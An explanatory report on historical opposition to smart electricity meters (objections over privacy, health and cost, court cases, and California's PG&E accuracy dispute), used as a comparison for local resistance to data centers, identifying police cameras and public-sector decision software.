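# Lessons from smart meter opposition for local resistance to AI infrastructure

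## What are smart meters, and what is being compared with them?

A smart meter is an electricity or gas meter that records use at short intervals and reports it remotely to the utility or supplier. Power companies began replacing large numbers of older meters with smart meters in the late 2000s, and from about 2009 some residents of North America and Europe resisted. They locked their old meters in place, lobbied town councils and went to court, citing privacy, health, cost and distrust of the companies.

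Most of the meters were installed despite opposition. *Global sustainability, innovation and governance dynamics of national smart electricity meter transitions* (Sovacool, Hook and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the world had fewer than 23.5 million smart meters in 2010 and 729.1 million in 2019. The *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering*, by the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), reports that the United States had 6.7 million in 2007 and 128.4 million at the end of 2023, or 76.8% of all its meters. The share is about 90% in the census division that includes Texas and about 25% in New England, but these figures don't show how much of the gap comes from resistance and how much from slow investment.

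Some AI systems, and the buildings that house them, now face similar local resistance. Residents oppose data centers, police cameras that identify faces or vehicles, and software that helps public agencies make decisions about people. The dispute over smart meters is older and better documented, and it is a useful comparison as long as readers keep the differences in mind.

### What the meter does

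A mechanical meter has a disc that turns as current flows and dials that record the total. An employee reads the dials about once a month, and the bill is based on the difference between two readings. A smart meter that records usage every 15 minutes takes 96 readings a day, or nearly 2,900 a month. These readings, called interval data, are detailed enough to show when people are at home.

The automated meter is an intermediate type that radios a billing total one way, so nobody has to walk up to the house to read it. FERC calls smart meters "advanced" meters in its reports and does not count automated ones, because an advanced meter must record use at least hourly and deliver the data at least daily. The distinction matters because utilities such as Kentucky Power already have automated meters and must show that upgrading to smart ones is worth the money.

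Van Aubel and Poll's *Smart metering in the Netherlands* describes how readings travel through the Dutch system. The meter stores 15-minute electricity readings for ten days, daily readings for 40 days and monthly readings for 13 months. No central database collects them in advance. An energy supplier that wants a customer's readings asks a data company that the grid operators own jointly. That company passes the request to the local grid operator, which fetches the data from the meter and sends them back along the same route. This can take up to a day. The household can also plug its own display into a separate port, which provides live readings every ten seconds.

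Smart meters communicate in both directions, so a utility can also send them commands. The most contentious is remote disconnection, which lets the company cut off a home without sending a worker. This saves labor, but an attacker who gained control of the switch could black out hospitals and police stations, and the Dutch grid operators dropped the function when their large-scale rollout began. Outage detection has been less contentious. With mechanical meters, a utility often learns of a power cut when customers call, whereas Dutch grid operators use smart meter data to detect and even predict failures.

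Interval data also make time-based prices possible. A mechanical meter cannot distinguish a kilowatt-hour (the standard unit on a bill) used at 3 a.m. from one used at 6 p.m., when demand is high and power costs more to generate. A household that uses ten kilowatt-hours a day, four of them in the evening peak, would pay $1.50 at a flat rate of 15 cents. At 30 cents in the peak and 10 cents otherwise, it would pay $1.80, or $1.40 if it moved two of the peak units to later in the night. Utilities say this saves everyone money because lower peak demand requires fewer power plants, but a family that cannot shift its cooking or heating would pay more under the same tariff.

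### Who decides, and who pays

In most American states, a private utility proposes smart meters and a utility commission rules on the proposal. The commission is the state body that approves utilities' investments, rates and conditions of service. If it approves the meters, customers normally pay for them through their electricity rates. These customers are called ratepayers, and they usually can't switch to another company.

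FERC describes two 2025 rulings that show how much a commission can change a utility's smart meter plan. Kentucky's commission granted Kentucky Power a certificate to install smart meters between 2026 and 2029. It let the company carry the cost on its books for later recovery, but reserved the right to review whether the spending was reasonable when the company next asks to change its rates. Rhode Island's commission agreed that Rhode Island Energy needed new meters but rejected the separate charge the company wanted to add for them. It capped the recovery of capital costs at $15.3 million and let customers decline the meters.

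Elsewhere, governments made the decision themselves. British Columbia's provincial government set a 2012 deadline for its public utility, BC Hydro, and did not let the province's utilities commission review the project, according to *Smart meters and public acceptance* (Hess, 2014). The project cost about a billion Canadian dollars. Dutch grid operators install the meters under national legislation, and the upper chamber of the Dutch parliament blocked the first version, mainly on privacy grounds. The British government committed to household smart meters in 2011, according to pv magazine's *Stricter rules for energy retailers as UK smart meter deployment slows* (2026). A ministry leads the program, the energy regulator Ofgem supervises it, and competing suppliers install the meters and recover the cost through their prices. By the end of June 2026, 75% of homes had a smart electricity meter,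 according to the official bulletin *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026). That figure includes 3.8% whose meter no longer communicated with the supplier and so worked much like an old one.

Whoever decides must also settle what happens to people who say no. Under an opt-out rule, a company or agency installs or uses a system by default, but individuals may refuse it, sometimes for a fee. Nevada's commission, for example, let customers choose a mechanical meter for $53 upfront and $9 a month after that. Under an opt-in rule, nobody installs or shares anything until the individual agrees. The same system can combine the two. Dutch households may refuse the meter (an opt-out), and a supplier needs explicit consent before it can see the 15-minute readings (an opt-in).

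Official labels can be misleading, as with Colorado's 2025 "Smart Meter Opt-In Program" law, which creates an opt-out. It requires utilities to write to residential customers 90, 60 and 30 days before installation and explain their right to refuse. This notice is unusually thorough, but customers who ignore all three letters can still expect a new meter.

### The AI deployments

A data center is a building full of computers that trains and runs AI models and other online services; the largest are called hyperscale. A technology company or developer chooses the site, and a town or county usually decides whether to allow a data center there. The operator pays for the building, but a data center also needs a great deal of electricity, and the new power lines and plants can raise other customers' bills, so the utility commission is involved here too. Local officials who are unsure can adopt a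 moratorium, a temporary halt on approvals that usually gives them time to write rules.

Police forces use two kinds of identifying camera. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, so the software must scan everyone in view to find the few people on the list. A license plate reader records the plates of passing vehicles in a searchable database, so an officer can look up where a car was last week as well as where it is now. Police departments typically use public money to buy or rent the equipment from a private company, sometimes with a city council vote and sometimes without. A database that the police set up to find stolen cars can later be used for quite different searches. Using a system or its data for purposes beyond the one announced is called function creep.

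Automated decisions in public services are harder to picture because there is nothing to see. A welfare office may use software to choose which claims to investigate for fraud, and a child protection agency may use it to rank the reports it receives. Some programs apply fixed rules that officials wrote, and others apply patterns that machine learning found in past cases. An official may review the output or simply pass it on. The agency chooses the software and taxpayers fund it, but the person affected often sees only a letter with the result.

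These cases differ from the meter mainly in how people encounter the technology. A utility puts a meter in every home, so nearly everyone has a small stake, and each household can in principle refuse for itself. Data centers stand in a few places, where their neighbors bear a large share of the burden, while their users live almost anywhere. Neighbors cannot opt out individually, so they have to refuse collectively, through a planning vote or a moratorium, which also binds those who wanted the project. People may not know that a camera is scanning them or an algorithm is scoring them, and they cannot refuse what they don't know about. Opposition to cameras and algorithms therefore tends to start only after a journalist, a lawsuit or a conspicuous mistake exposes them, whereas households learned about the meter when an installer came to the door.

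### What legitimacy means here

Legitimacy is the belief of the people affected by a decision that whoever made it had the right to do so and decided fairly. This is the descriptive sense of the word, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* associates with the sociologist Max Weber. Philosophers also use the word normatively, for whether an authority's claim to rule is in fact justified, but the descriptive sense is the one that matters for explaining protest. Tyler's (2006) *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* says that people who think an authority is appropriate, proper and just feel they ought to defer to its decisions, and so follow them voluntarily. Without that belief, an authority has to fall back on inducement or force, and both are expensive for a utility that has to reach a million homes.

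People judging a project tend to ask whether the decision was made fairly, whether the costs and benefits are shared fairly, and whether they can trust whoever is deciding. These three questions come from research on wind farms. *Social acceptance of renewable energy innovation* (Wüstenhagen and colleagues, 2007) separates community acceptance from broad political support to explain why the public could favor renewable energy in general while specific projects ran into trouble. *Explaining Factors Leading to Community Acceptance of Wind Energy* (De Luca, Nardi and colleagues, 2020) attributes community acceptance to procedural justice, distributional justice and trust. It also grades procedures by how much they involve the public, from information through consultation to participation in the decision. A letter that gives the date of a meter installation reaches only the lowest grade, information.

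The three questions are connected, and researchers disagree about which comes first. De Luca and colleagues treat trust as a consequence of good governance and fair process. Miguel, Robaina and colleagues (2026), in *Public participation, institutional trust, and distributive justice in wind and solar projects*, put trust first. They surveyed 300 residents of central Portugal and found that trust in institutions strongly predicted whether people thought benefits and burdens were fairly shared. Knowing that a project had gone through a formal environmental assessment made no measurable difference. A single survey cannot establish which belief produced the other. If trust follows from fair process, an unpopular company can earn it by holding a better hearing, but if trust comes first, residents will discount even a good hearing from a company that has let them down before.

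Wind farms are also more like data centers than like meters, since wind farms and data centers are both large and people have to live beside them. But the questions about fairness still apply to meters. British Columbia's decision to bypass its own commission raises questions about fair procedure, and the charge on every ratepayer's bill raises questions about whether costs are shared fairly.

### Ignorance or distrust

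Companies that meet resistance often assume that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it, which is called the information-deficit view. Hess cites 2010 research by General Electric that found only 10% opposition to smart meters and attributed it to lack of knowledge. On this view, the remedy is to inform people through brochures, websites and advertisements about savings.

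The rival view is that opposition comes from distrust, and that many opponents understand the company's promises but doubt it will keep them. Hess, who favors this view, cites a 2011 national survey of Americans by the researcher Lineweber. Respondents liked the benefits that utilities claimed for smart meters but often doubted they would see them, and about 20% strongly opposed installation. Lineweber concluded that utilities needed to educate customers less than they needed to reassure them with reasons to believe the claims.

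If ignorance causes the opposition, a clear explanation should reduce it whoever gives the explanation. If distrust is the cause, the same explanation should work when it comes from a source people believe, but fail or even backfire when it comes from the utility. Lineweber's result favors distrust, since people accepted the description of a benefit but rejected the idea that they would receive it. Ignorance could still explain opposition on particular points. In British Columbia, some news reports linked house fires to the new meters, while experts blamed faulty wiring. A better explanation might have changed minds there, if people believed the experts.

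### Safety-relevant deployment

Public refusal matters more for some technologies than for others. A deployment is safety-relevant if it protects people only when the public cooperates, or if its dangers depend on where it is built and who oversees it.

A contact-tracing app, which warns phone owners that they have been near someone with an infectious disease, fits the first half of that definition. It registers a meeting only if both people have installed it. If 60% of a population installs it and people mix at random, the app covers 36% of meetings (0.6 × 0.6). At 30%, it covers 9%. Halving the number of users cuts coverage to a quarter of what it was, so refusal by a minority reduces protection for everybody, including those who installed the app.

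A data center that trains the most capable AI models can work without its neighbors' cooperation. The danger is what the models could do if they were stolen, misused or badly controlled, and that depends partly on which government can inspect the site and how well the operator guards it. A county that turns the project away may give regulators more time, or may send it somewhere with weaker supervision.

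## What did opponents of smart meters object to?

Opponents of smart meters in North America raised health more often than privacy, cost or any other objection. The main evidence is Hess's count of the reasons that campaign websites and newspapers gave, along with a public inquiry in Michigan.

### Counting the objections

Hess examined 75 websites from a list compiled by the EMF Safety Network, a campaign group concerned with electromagnetic fields, after excluding 12 that were incomplete or no longer worked. Health was the only or main reason for opposing the meters on 31 of the sites. The other 44 listed more objections, which always included health, nearly always privacy, and often cost, fire and security. People who believed that a meter had made them ill tended to run the sites about health, while statewide coalitions tended to publish the longer lists.

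All 75 sites mentioned health, but this count doesn't measure how common health worries were among opponents in general. A network that formed around electromagnetic fields will mostly link to sites concerned about them.

Hess's count of newspaper coverage doesn't have that problem. He searched a news database for smart meter articles from British Columbia and from seven US states that had adopted opt-outs. The search found 499, nearly all from 2010 to 2013, and he kept the 120 that discussed public concern. An article could mention several objections, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

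| Objection | British Columbia (49 articles) | California (37 articles) | Six other US states (34 articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 37 (76%) | 31 (84%) | 26 (76%) |
| Cost | 16 (33%) | 15 (41%) | 8 (24%) |
| Privacy | 11 (22%) | 11 (30%) | 16 (47%) |
| Security (theft, terrorism) | 3 (6%) | 3 (8%) | 6 (18%) |
| Fire | 3 (6%) | 1 (3%) | 3 (9%) |
| Other | 1 (2%) | 0 | 3 (9%) |

Newspapers have their own bias toward health complaints, because a customer who says a meter made her sick makes a better story than a dispute over rates. Coverage also changed during a rollout, with stories about cost overruns tending to run at the start and stories about health after the meters were installed.

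The Michigan Public Service Commission's *U-17000 Report to the Commission* (2012) tallies public comments on smart meters. The commission invited the comments in January 2012, when it ordered companies to explain their meter plans. Its staff logged 397 commenters, counting anyone who wrote several times only once. The most common subject, in 334 comments (84%), was the wish to opt out or refuse installation, which people expressed whatever they disliked about the meters. Health came up in 304 comments (77%), privacy in 193 (49%), the legality of installation in 106 (27%), cyber security in 71 (18%) and the effect on bills in 69 (17%). Only ten comments questioned the meters' accuracy.

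These people chose to write in, so the percentages describe motivated opponents, not Michigan customers as a whole. But they didn't come from the EMF network's list, and health appears in almost the same share of their comments as of the newspaper articles. That is fairly good evidence that health was the most common objection among active opponents. The comments provide little evidence about everyone else, and the 2011 national survey that Hess cites had no questions about health.

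Other objections were more prominent outside North America. Dutch opponents objected on privacy grounds, while opponents in the Australian state of Victoria complained mainly about cost. Cost was also the main concern of the 500 people who backed a British consumer group's call to delay the rollout. European meters mostly send readings along power lines, while North American ones usually use radio, which Hess suggests may partly explain the difference in objections.

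### Privacy: what a reading every 15 minutes reveals

A house's meter might record 0.03 kilowatt-hours every quarter of an hour during the night. That is an average of 0.12 kilowatts, roughly what a refrigerator and a few devices on standby draw. If the readings fall to this baseline at 11 p.m. and rise at 6:30 a.m., the residents were probably asleep in between. If they also fall to it from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. every weekday, the house is probably empty during working hours. Two weeks of readings at the baseline in August suggest a vacation.

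Appliances cause rises in a household's electricity use that differ in size, length and timing. A 4.5-kilowatt water heater adds more than a kilowatt-hour to a 15-minute reading. An electric car charging at seven kilowatts adds 1.75 kilowatt-hours to every reading for several hours. Grow lamps switch on for the same long stretch each day. Researchers have built libraries of these patterns, called load signatures, and software can compare a household's readings with them.

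Short uses of an appliance are harder to spot. A two-kilowatt kettle running for three minutes adds 0.1 kilowatt-hours to the reading, the same as a 400-watt heater running for the full 15 minutes. Hourly readings, which Consumers Energy planned to collect in Michigan, show even less detail. The inferences can also be wrong, because a dishwasher on a timer can suggest that somebody is home.

Bugden and Stedman's *A synthetic view of acceptance and engagement with smart meters* (2019) lists four privacy concerns from the researcher Quinn. Someone with the data could learn a household's routines, watch it in real time, sell the information, or find out when the house is empty and rob it. How realistic each concern is depends on the system. In the Dutch system, readings can take a day to reach a supplier, so the supplier couldn't watch a home live. British Columbia's privacy commissioner investigated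 BC Hydro and found that it had not fully complied with privacy standards.

Residents of Naperville, Illinois, took the privacy argument to federal court. They could invoke the Fourth Amendment, the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, because it restrains governments, though not private companies, and the city owns its electric utility. With the help of an $11 million federal grant, Naperville installed meters that recorded use every 15 minutes, and kept the data for up to three years. Residents could not refuse a meter. They could ask for one with its radio switched off, but it recorded the same data, which somebody had to collect by hand. The residents' group sued in 2011, and the city began installing the meters in 2012, according to the trade news site Smart Cities Dive.

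In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that collecting smart meter readings was a search. The case ended without a trial, so the court had to assume that the group was right about what the data reveal. The judges compared the readings with the evidence in *Kyllo*, a 2001 Supreme Court case in which police used a thermal imager to infer that someone was growing marijuana under lamps in a house. Smart meter data would let police draw the same conclusion with more confidence, for many homes and over many years. Naperville argued that residents had given up their privacy by choosing to buy its electricity. The court answered that "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all."

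The judges then held that the search was reasonable, so the city needed no warrant and the residents lost. Utility employees, not the police, collected the data, and they did not enter anyone's home or try to prosecute anyone. The city had also promised not to give customer data to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges also counted faster repairs after power cuts, time-based prices and lower labor costs in the program's favor. They warned that their conclusion could change if a city took readings more often, or if police or other officials could access the data more easily.

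The digital rights group EFF described the ruling as the first on whether the Fourth Amendment protects smart meter data. That protection may not last, because the court called the readings a search only until such meters come into general public use, as Kerr (2018) pointed out in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*. More than three quarters of American meters are now smart, so a city could argue that they already have. Residents could reply that the exception covers technology the public itself routinely uses, and householders don't use these meters to look into each other's homes.

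Opponents were right about what interval data can reveal, and a federal court agreed with them on this point. The judges added that Naperville could have avoided the dispute by giving residents a genuine chance to consent.

### Health: the radio in the meter

Wireless meters send their readings by radio, and the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits people's exposure to radio energy. The Michigan Public Service Commission's staff reviewed the evidence on smart meters and judged the health risk insignificant. They relied partly on a 2011 report by the California Council on Science and Technology, which found that properly installed meters emit a fraction of what the limits allow. They also cited the Electric Power Research Institute, a utility-funded body, which had measured a widely used model and found that exposure was low because the signal weakened quickly with distance and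 the meter transmitted only a small fraction of the time.

Distance and intermittent transmission both reduce radio exposure, and their effects multiply. In open space, exposure falls with the square of the distance, so a person ten feet from a transmitter receives a hundredth of the exposure at one foot. If the transmitter is on 1% of the time, average exposure falls by another factor of a hundred, to a ten-thousandth of what a constant signal would give at one foot.

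The utilities made a weaker case than the evidence allowed. When the commission asked for scientific information on safety, Consumers Energy provided none. Detroit Edison sent papers from utility trade associations and studies of one manufacturer's equipment.

Many campaigners had a different objection. The FCC limits protect people from heating, and these campaigners feared that weaker fields might do harm in some other way. In January 2012, a county health agency in Santa Cruz, California, noted that nobody had data on such effects from smart meters and recommended precaution. A measurement below the heating limit doesn't answer this concern. Evidence from phone use answers it better, because people hold phones against their heads. If weak radio fields caused cancer, it should show up in heavy phone users long before it showed up in people with a meter on an outside wall.

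In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified radio fields as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". It based this decision mainly on two large studies that found more phone use among people with certain brain or nerve tumors than among people without them. The agency's panel judged the evidence on environmental exposure, the kind a meter produces, inadequate for any conclusion.

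The WHO has since commissioned 12 systematic reviews of radio fields and health. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024), the review on cancer in humans, combined 63 articles with participants from 22 countries. Mobile phone users had 1.01 times non-users' risk of glioma, a brain cancer (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.13). The risk did not rise with years of use or total hours of calls. If phones raised the risk as much as some of the earlier studies implied, national cancer registries would have recorded more brain cancer than they did.

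The same review found that fixed transmitters, such as broadcasting antennas and phone masts, probably do not increase childhood leukemia. Its finding on brain tumors in children was less certain, and it found no eligible studies of the main cancers in adults. Fixed transmitters resemble smart meters more closely than phones do, so the lack of adult studies is a gap in the more relevant evidence.

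The animal review, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (Mevissen et al., 2025), was less reassuring. It examined 52 studies and found little or no sign of cancer in most organs, but it reported high-certainty evidence that exposure made two tumors more common in male rats: glioma and a nerve-tissue tumor in the heart. Mevissen and colleagues cautioned that the result is hard to apply to humans because nobody knows how the fields would cause cancer or which measure of dose matters.

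Scientists at Germany's radiation protection office have since criticized the animal review at length. *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026), from the Australian radiation regulator ARPANSA, summarizes their criticism. They say the reviewers departed from their published plan, never combined the results statistically and made numerous errors. Staff from both agencies helped write the human review, so a wary reader may not see the agencies as neutral, though that doesn't make the criticism wrong.

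*The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) criticizes all 12 reviews, arguing that they give no assurance of safety. *Commentary: Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure* (2026) defends the reviews against similar criticism, saying that several stressed the poor quality of the underlying studies instead of dismissing the risks, and that expert bodies have found no consistent, confirmed harm below the limits. In 2019 and again in 2024, the cancer agency's advisers listed radio fields as a high priority for re-evaluation. The agency had not set a date by late 2025, according to *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection*.

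For smart meters, the human evidence deserves more weight than the rat studies. It doesn't rule out a cancer risk from a device that transmits briefly from several feet away, but it makes one very unlikely.

Many opponents reported headaches, poor sleep and fatigue after the meters arrived. Between 3% and 5% of people report symptoms that they attribute to radio fields, according to *What is the effect of alarmist media and radiofrequency electromagnetic field (RF-EMF) exposure on salivary cortisol and non-specific symptoms?* (2025). Scientists test the link with double-blind experiments, in which neither the volunteer nor the experimenter knows whether the transmitter is on. *Electromagnetic exposure safety assessment of electromagnetic security gates* (2026) reviews the literature and finds that controlled studies have not established a consistent causal link. Researchers have also looked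 for biological markers, but Verrender, Manley and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for Biomarkers Which May Explain Idiopathic Environmental Intolerance*, say there is no clear evidence that exposure changes them and that the research is still limited.

The symptoms can still be real. Expecting harm can cause headaches and sleeplessness, which doctors call the nocebo effect, and other illnesses can cause the same complaints. The WHO's preferred term for the condition is "idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields", where "idiopathic" means that the cause is unknown. A customer may still be unable to sleep after the utility proves that its meter's radio is within the limits. If expectation plays a part, forcing a meter on someone who fears it could make that person feel worse.

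Biolchini (2013), in *Smart meters*, reported that pages of personal testimony were at risk of being removed from Michigan's review of Detroit Edison's proposed opt-out. One Ann Arbor resident had prepared a plea to keep her account of the health effects she had experienced in the record. A commission can reasonably doubt what caused such symptoms, but people whose accounts are struck from the record are unlikely to feel heard.

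### Cost, security and fire

On cost, opponents argued that ratepayers would pay for meters that mainly benefited the utility. Michigan's attorney general told the Michigan Public Service Commission that the benefits did not exceed the cost to ratepayers. Consumers Energy estimated that its meters would cost $750 million and save $2 billion over 20 years, but it did not break the savings down. Detroit Edison expected to spend $447 million and save $65 million a year, which looks like a payback of about seven years, but the savings included gas meters and the cost did not. The commission's staff said both companies could have given more detail on how they calculated savings, so customers had little information for checking the estimates.

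Individual bills could also go up. Bugden and Stedman note that mechanical meters tend to run slow as they age. A customer with an accurate replacement may therefore pay for electricity that the old meter missed. That makes an unexpected increase hard to interpret, as customers found in California, where many disputed their new bills.

Opponents used "security" for two separate dangers. One was that burglars could learn from the meter data when a house was empty. They would first have to get hold of the data, which Detroit Edison and Consumers Energy both said they encrypted. The other was an attack on the grid itself. The remote disconnection switch made this a serious concern, since even the Dutch grid operators gave that function up. Fires, which experts in British Columbia blamed on faulty wiring, came up in only seven of the 120 articles in Hess's sample.

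### A coalition of left, right and health campaigners

Hess found that only seven of the 75 websites belonged to right-wing groups, although commentators often treated smart meter opposition as a right-wing cause. These groups wrote mostly about privacy and government intrusion, and often about Agenda 21, a United Nations plan for sustainable development that they saw as a threat to local freedom. Some got a lot of attention. Thelma Taormina, the founder of a Houston group, became famous in the Tea Party, a conservative movement, after she used a gun to keep an installer off her property. People on the left opposed the meters too, and at one protest in Los Angeles, Tea Party supporters joined members of Occupy, a left-wing movement against economic inequality.

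Party positions also varied. In British Columbia the governing Liberals, the province's right-wing party, supported the meters, and the left-leaning New Democrats attacked the program. In Ontario it was the other way round, and the Conservative opposition leader called the meters tax machines.

In Michigan, one group believed the meters had harmed their health, another group of Tea Party members feared spying, and a business association objected to the cost. These groups could not have agreed on what was wrong with the meter, but they could all support a right to refuse it. Statewide coalitions had good reason to publish long lists of objections, since each item could attract supporters who cared little about the others. The variety of objections also made the movement hard to argue with, because a utility that convinced everybody the radio was safe would still have faced people who objected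 to the data collection or the price.

### Did opponents just need better information?

Some evidence supported the information-deficit view. Karlin (2012), in *Public Acceptance of Smart Meters*, cites a 2010 survey of 1,678 American consumers, more than half of whom had never heard of a smart meter. Karlin thought utilities could prevent much of the backlash with better communication, which for her meant consulting people as well as informing them. In the 20 US rollouts she examined, most of the outreach explained a decision the utility had already made. Sixteen utilities described the meters' benefits on their websites, but only three had held a public comment period and only one let customers opt in.

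Raimi and Carrico (2016), in *Understanding and beliefs about smart energy technology*, tested whether people who know more about smart meters are more accepting of them. They surveyed 305 Americans online in March 2014, asked them to define a smart meter in their own words and scored the answers from 0 to 3. Almost two thirds showed no understanding. About a quarter thought it was an intelligence test, and 12% thought it was a parking meter. Respondents then rated how much the meters help and threaten health, privacy, security, affordable electricity and the climate.

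People who knew more about smart meters thought the meters were worse for health. On the other four subjects, knowledge alone made no significant difference. Raimi and Carrico also compared states where at least 75% of meters were smart with states where less than 25% were. Respondents in the high-rollout states understood the meters better but expected less benefit for the climate and affordability.

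The study doesn't prove that information turns people against meters. The relationships were weak, and people who already worried about their health may have read more about the subject. The comparison between states is also hard to interpret, because residents of the high-rollout states had seen more of the controversy as well as more of the meters. Those states were California, Maryland, Michigan, Nevada, Texas and Vermont, and all but Texas are on Hess's list of states where opposition had led to opt-outs. By contrast, people who knew more about the smart grid as a whole were more optimistic about its effects on the climate, bills and security, so doubts seem to begin when the technology reaches a person's own house.

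One result counts against the view that opposition comes from distrust of utilities. Respondents were more willing to accept a free meter from their utility (about 5.4 on a seven-point scale) than from an environmental group (4.6) or another company (4.0). Raimi and Carrico suggest that fear of the technology may matter more than distrust of the utility. But the offer was hypothetical, and people may have wondered why anyone other than their utility would give them a meter.

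The two surveys in Ithaca, a university town in New York, produced conflicting results. Before a rollout there in 2017, Bugden and Stedman surveyed 609 homeowners. Nearly 79% leaned toward accepting the meters, and familiarity was the strongest predictor of acceptance, ahead of concern about climate change. This seems to support the case for giving people more information, but the homeowners rated their own familiarity instead of taking a test. One item asked whether they knew how their household would benefit from a smart meter. Someone who expects no benefit can hardly agree with that, so the familiarity measure may partly reflect approval of the meters.

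A second survey, two years after the meters went in, gave Bugden and Stedman a better test of whether living with the meters made homeowners more accepting of them. Bugden and Stedman (2021) found in *Unfulfilled promise* that acceptance had stayed level or fallen on all four dimensions they measured, even though the program had put real effort into engaging customers. They had described Ithaca's liberal, educated and wealthy homeowners as close to a best case for a rollout, so neither hostile politics nor a lack of outreach easily explains the result.

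## Why did accurate meters fail to win trust in California?

In 2006 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved a plan by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the private utility for much of northern and central California, to install smart meters for its customers. By the summer of 2009 installers were working around Bakersfield, in the hot San Joaquin Valley. Electricity bills there rose sharply at about the same time, and customers blamed the meters. At one town hall meeting a customer asked how a $300 bill had risen to almost $1,100, according to Electronic Design's *Independent Report Clears California Smart Meters, Faults Utility*.

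Two state senators took up the complaints. On October 14 the CPUC (2009) announced that an independent expert chosen by the commission would test PG&E's meters and billing software. The commission also told PG&E to report complaints weekly.

### What the testers found

The commission hired Structure Consulting Group, a Houston consultancy that specializes in the energy industry. The firm's *PG&E Advanced Metering Assessment Report* came out on September 2, 2010, after five months of work. A meter passed if its reading was within 2% of the electricity that flowed through it, which is the commission's standard.

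| Meters tested | Number | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| New smart meters from PG&E warehouses, in a laboratory | 156 | 156 |
| Smart meters in homes that had not complained | 531 | 531 |
| Smart meters in homes that had complained | 36 | 36 |
| New smart meters, tested at homes due for a replacement | 44 | 44 |
| Old mechanical meters in homes | 147 | 141 |

In the laboratory, the smart meters recorded between 99.81% and 100.15% of the true amount of electricity. In people's homes, technicians took each meter out of its socket and ran it under heavy and light loads in a calibrated test set. At 19 homes where customers had complained, they also left a second meter running beside the smart meter, and the readings matched. They then followed readings through PG&E's computers to the bill and found the totals correct.

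The consultants then looked at PG&E's list of 2,915 complaints. It included 1,378 separate households with complaints about electricity, of which 1,066 had enough history for a detailed analysis. The consultants reported that 86% of these households had used less electricity per day in the summer of 2009 than in the hotter summer of 2006, when they still had their old meters. If the new meters had been overcounting badly, most of them should have shown an increase.

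Structure attributed the complaints to a combination of weather, household changes, prices and poor service. The summer of 2009 was two to three degrees hotter than the previous two summers. Some households had added a room or a pool, and some had probably paid too little for years because their old meter ran slow. PG&E also charged more per unit as a household's monthly use rose, and the commission had recently let it raise the top rates steeply. Customers in Fresno paid 11 cents per kilowatt-hour at the lowest rate and 44 cents at the highest, so an extra 300 kilowatt-hours of air conditioning would cost $33 at the lowest rate and $132 at the highest. Few customers knew that rates had changed, but they could all see the new meter.

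PG&E made things worse by handling complaints badly. Structure interviewed 20 of the customers who had complained, and on average they had waited four and a half months for a resolution. They said PG&E assumed they were wrong until they proved otherwise. The company didn't offer them the hourly usage data from their smart meters, which might have shown where their electricity was going. ABC7 News reported that PG&E's billing system flagged a bill for review only if it was $1,700 higher than the previous month's, a threshold the company later cut to $300. Structure also criticized the commission for closing complaints when the customer was still dissatisfied.

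### Why the report did not end the dispute

The commission's president, Michael Peevey, hoped the findings would "help ease minds about the accuracy of Smart Meters", according to a CPUC press release (2010). About a dozen critics spoke at the meeting where the commission received the report. Most talked about health, not accuracy, Pleasanton Weekly reported.

Structure had not studied health, so its report could not address campaigners' health concerns. The EMF Safety Network, a campaign group, had asked the commission that April for public hearings on health and a moratorium on installation. In December the commissioners refused the moratorium by four votes to one. Peevey told the group to take its concerns to the federal government, according to CBS News' *Regulators Decide Not To Block Installation Of PG&E Smart Meters*. Exposure limits are indeed federal, but the campaigners still had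 no hearing in the state that had approved the meters.

Other critics still doubted the meters' accuracy and wanted to check the report. San Francisco had petitioned in June 2010 for a halt to installation until the commission finished investigating, and several other local governments had joined it. After the report came out, the city asked the commission to review it in a public proceeding. So did The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group, and the Division of Ratepayer Advocates, an office inside the commission that represents customers.

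The commission closed the case, as PG&E wanted. CPUC's *Decision Denying the City and County of San Francisco's Petition* (2010) held that the city had produced no new facts to show that the meters were inaccurate, and that other proceedings could deal with service and cost. On health, it cited the EMF Safety Network's application, which the commission had rejected earlier that month. In *Comments of The Utility Reform Network on Proposed Decision*, TURN's lawyer, Hawiger (2010), conceded that a draft of the ruling contained no legal error but wrote that the public's trust in the commission "should be sorely shaken".

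Hawiger also had technical objections. The perfect score in people's homes left out two smart meters that had malfunctioned. PG&E had, without permission, swapped or tested the meters at four homes that Structure had picked for its side-by-side comparison. The smart meters also read 0.364% higher on average than the mechanical ones.

None of this could explain a bill that had tripled. On a $300 bill, 0.364% is about a dollar. One of the excluded meters had been reporting zero use for almost six months, so its owner was paying too little. Structure retrieved the four swapped meters, found nothing wrong with them in the laboratory, and picked other homes instead. The swaps still damaged trust, because the company under investigation had interfered with the evidence.

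The sample was also too small to find rare faults. If a random sample of *n* items contains no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). For the 531 meters from homes without complaints, that limit is nearly 0.6%, or about 18,000 of the 3.1 million electric smart meters PG&E had installed by June 2010. For the 36 meters from homes with complaints, it is about 8%. So the tests could rule out a fault in most meters, but not a fault in one meter in a few thousand.

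PG&E found such a fault seven months later. In April 2011 it told the commission that 1,480 meters overstated electricity use when the temperature was between roughly 100 and 115°F, mostly by 5% to 13%, according to CPUC's *Smart Meter Performance* (2011). In Clanon's *New problem found with PG&E SMs* (2011), an email exchange between the commission's executive director and PG&E, a staff member explained how the fault had escaped notice. The industry's standard test temperatures were outside the range where the fault occurred. The meters had been sending an error signal, but nobody had understood what it meant. Structure had also missed the fault. It had heated only six meters, to 122°F.

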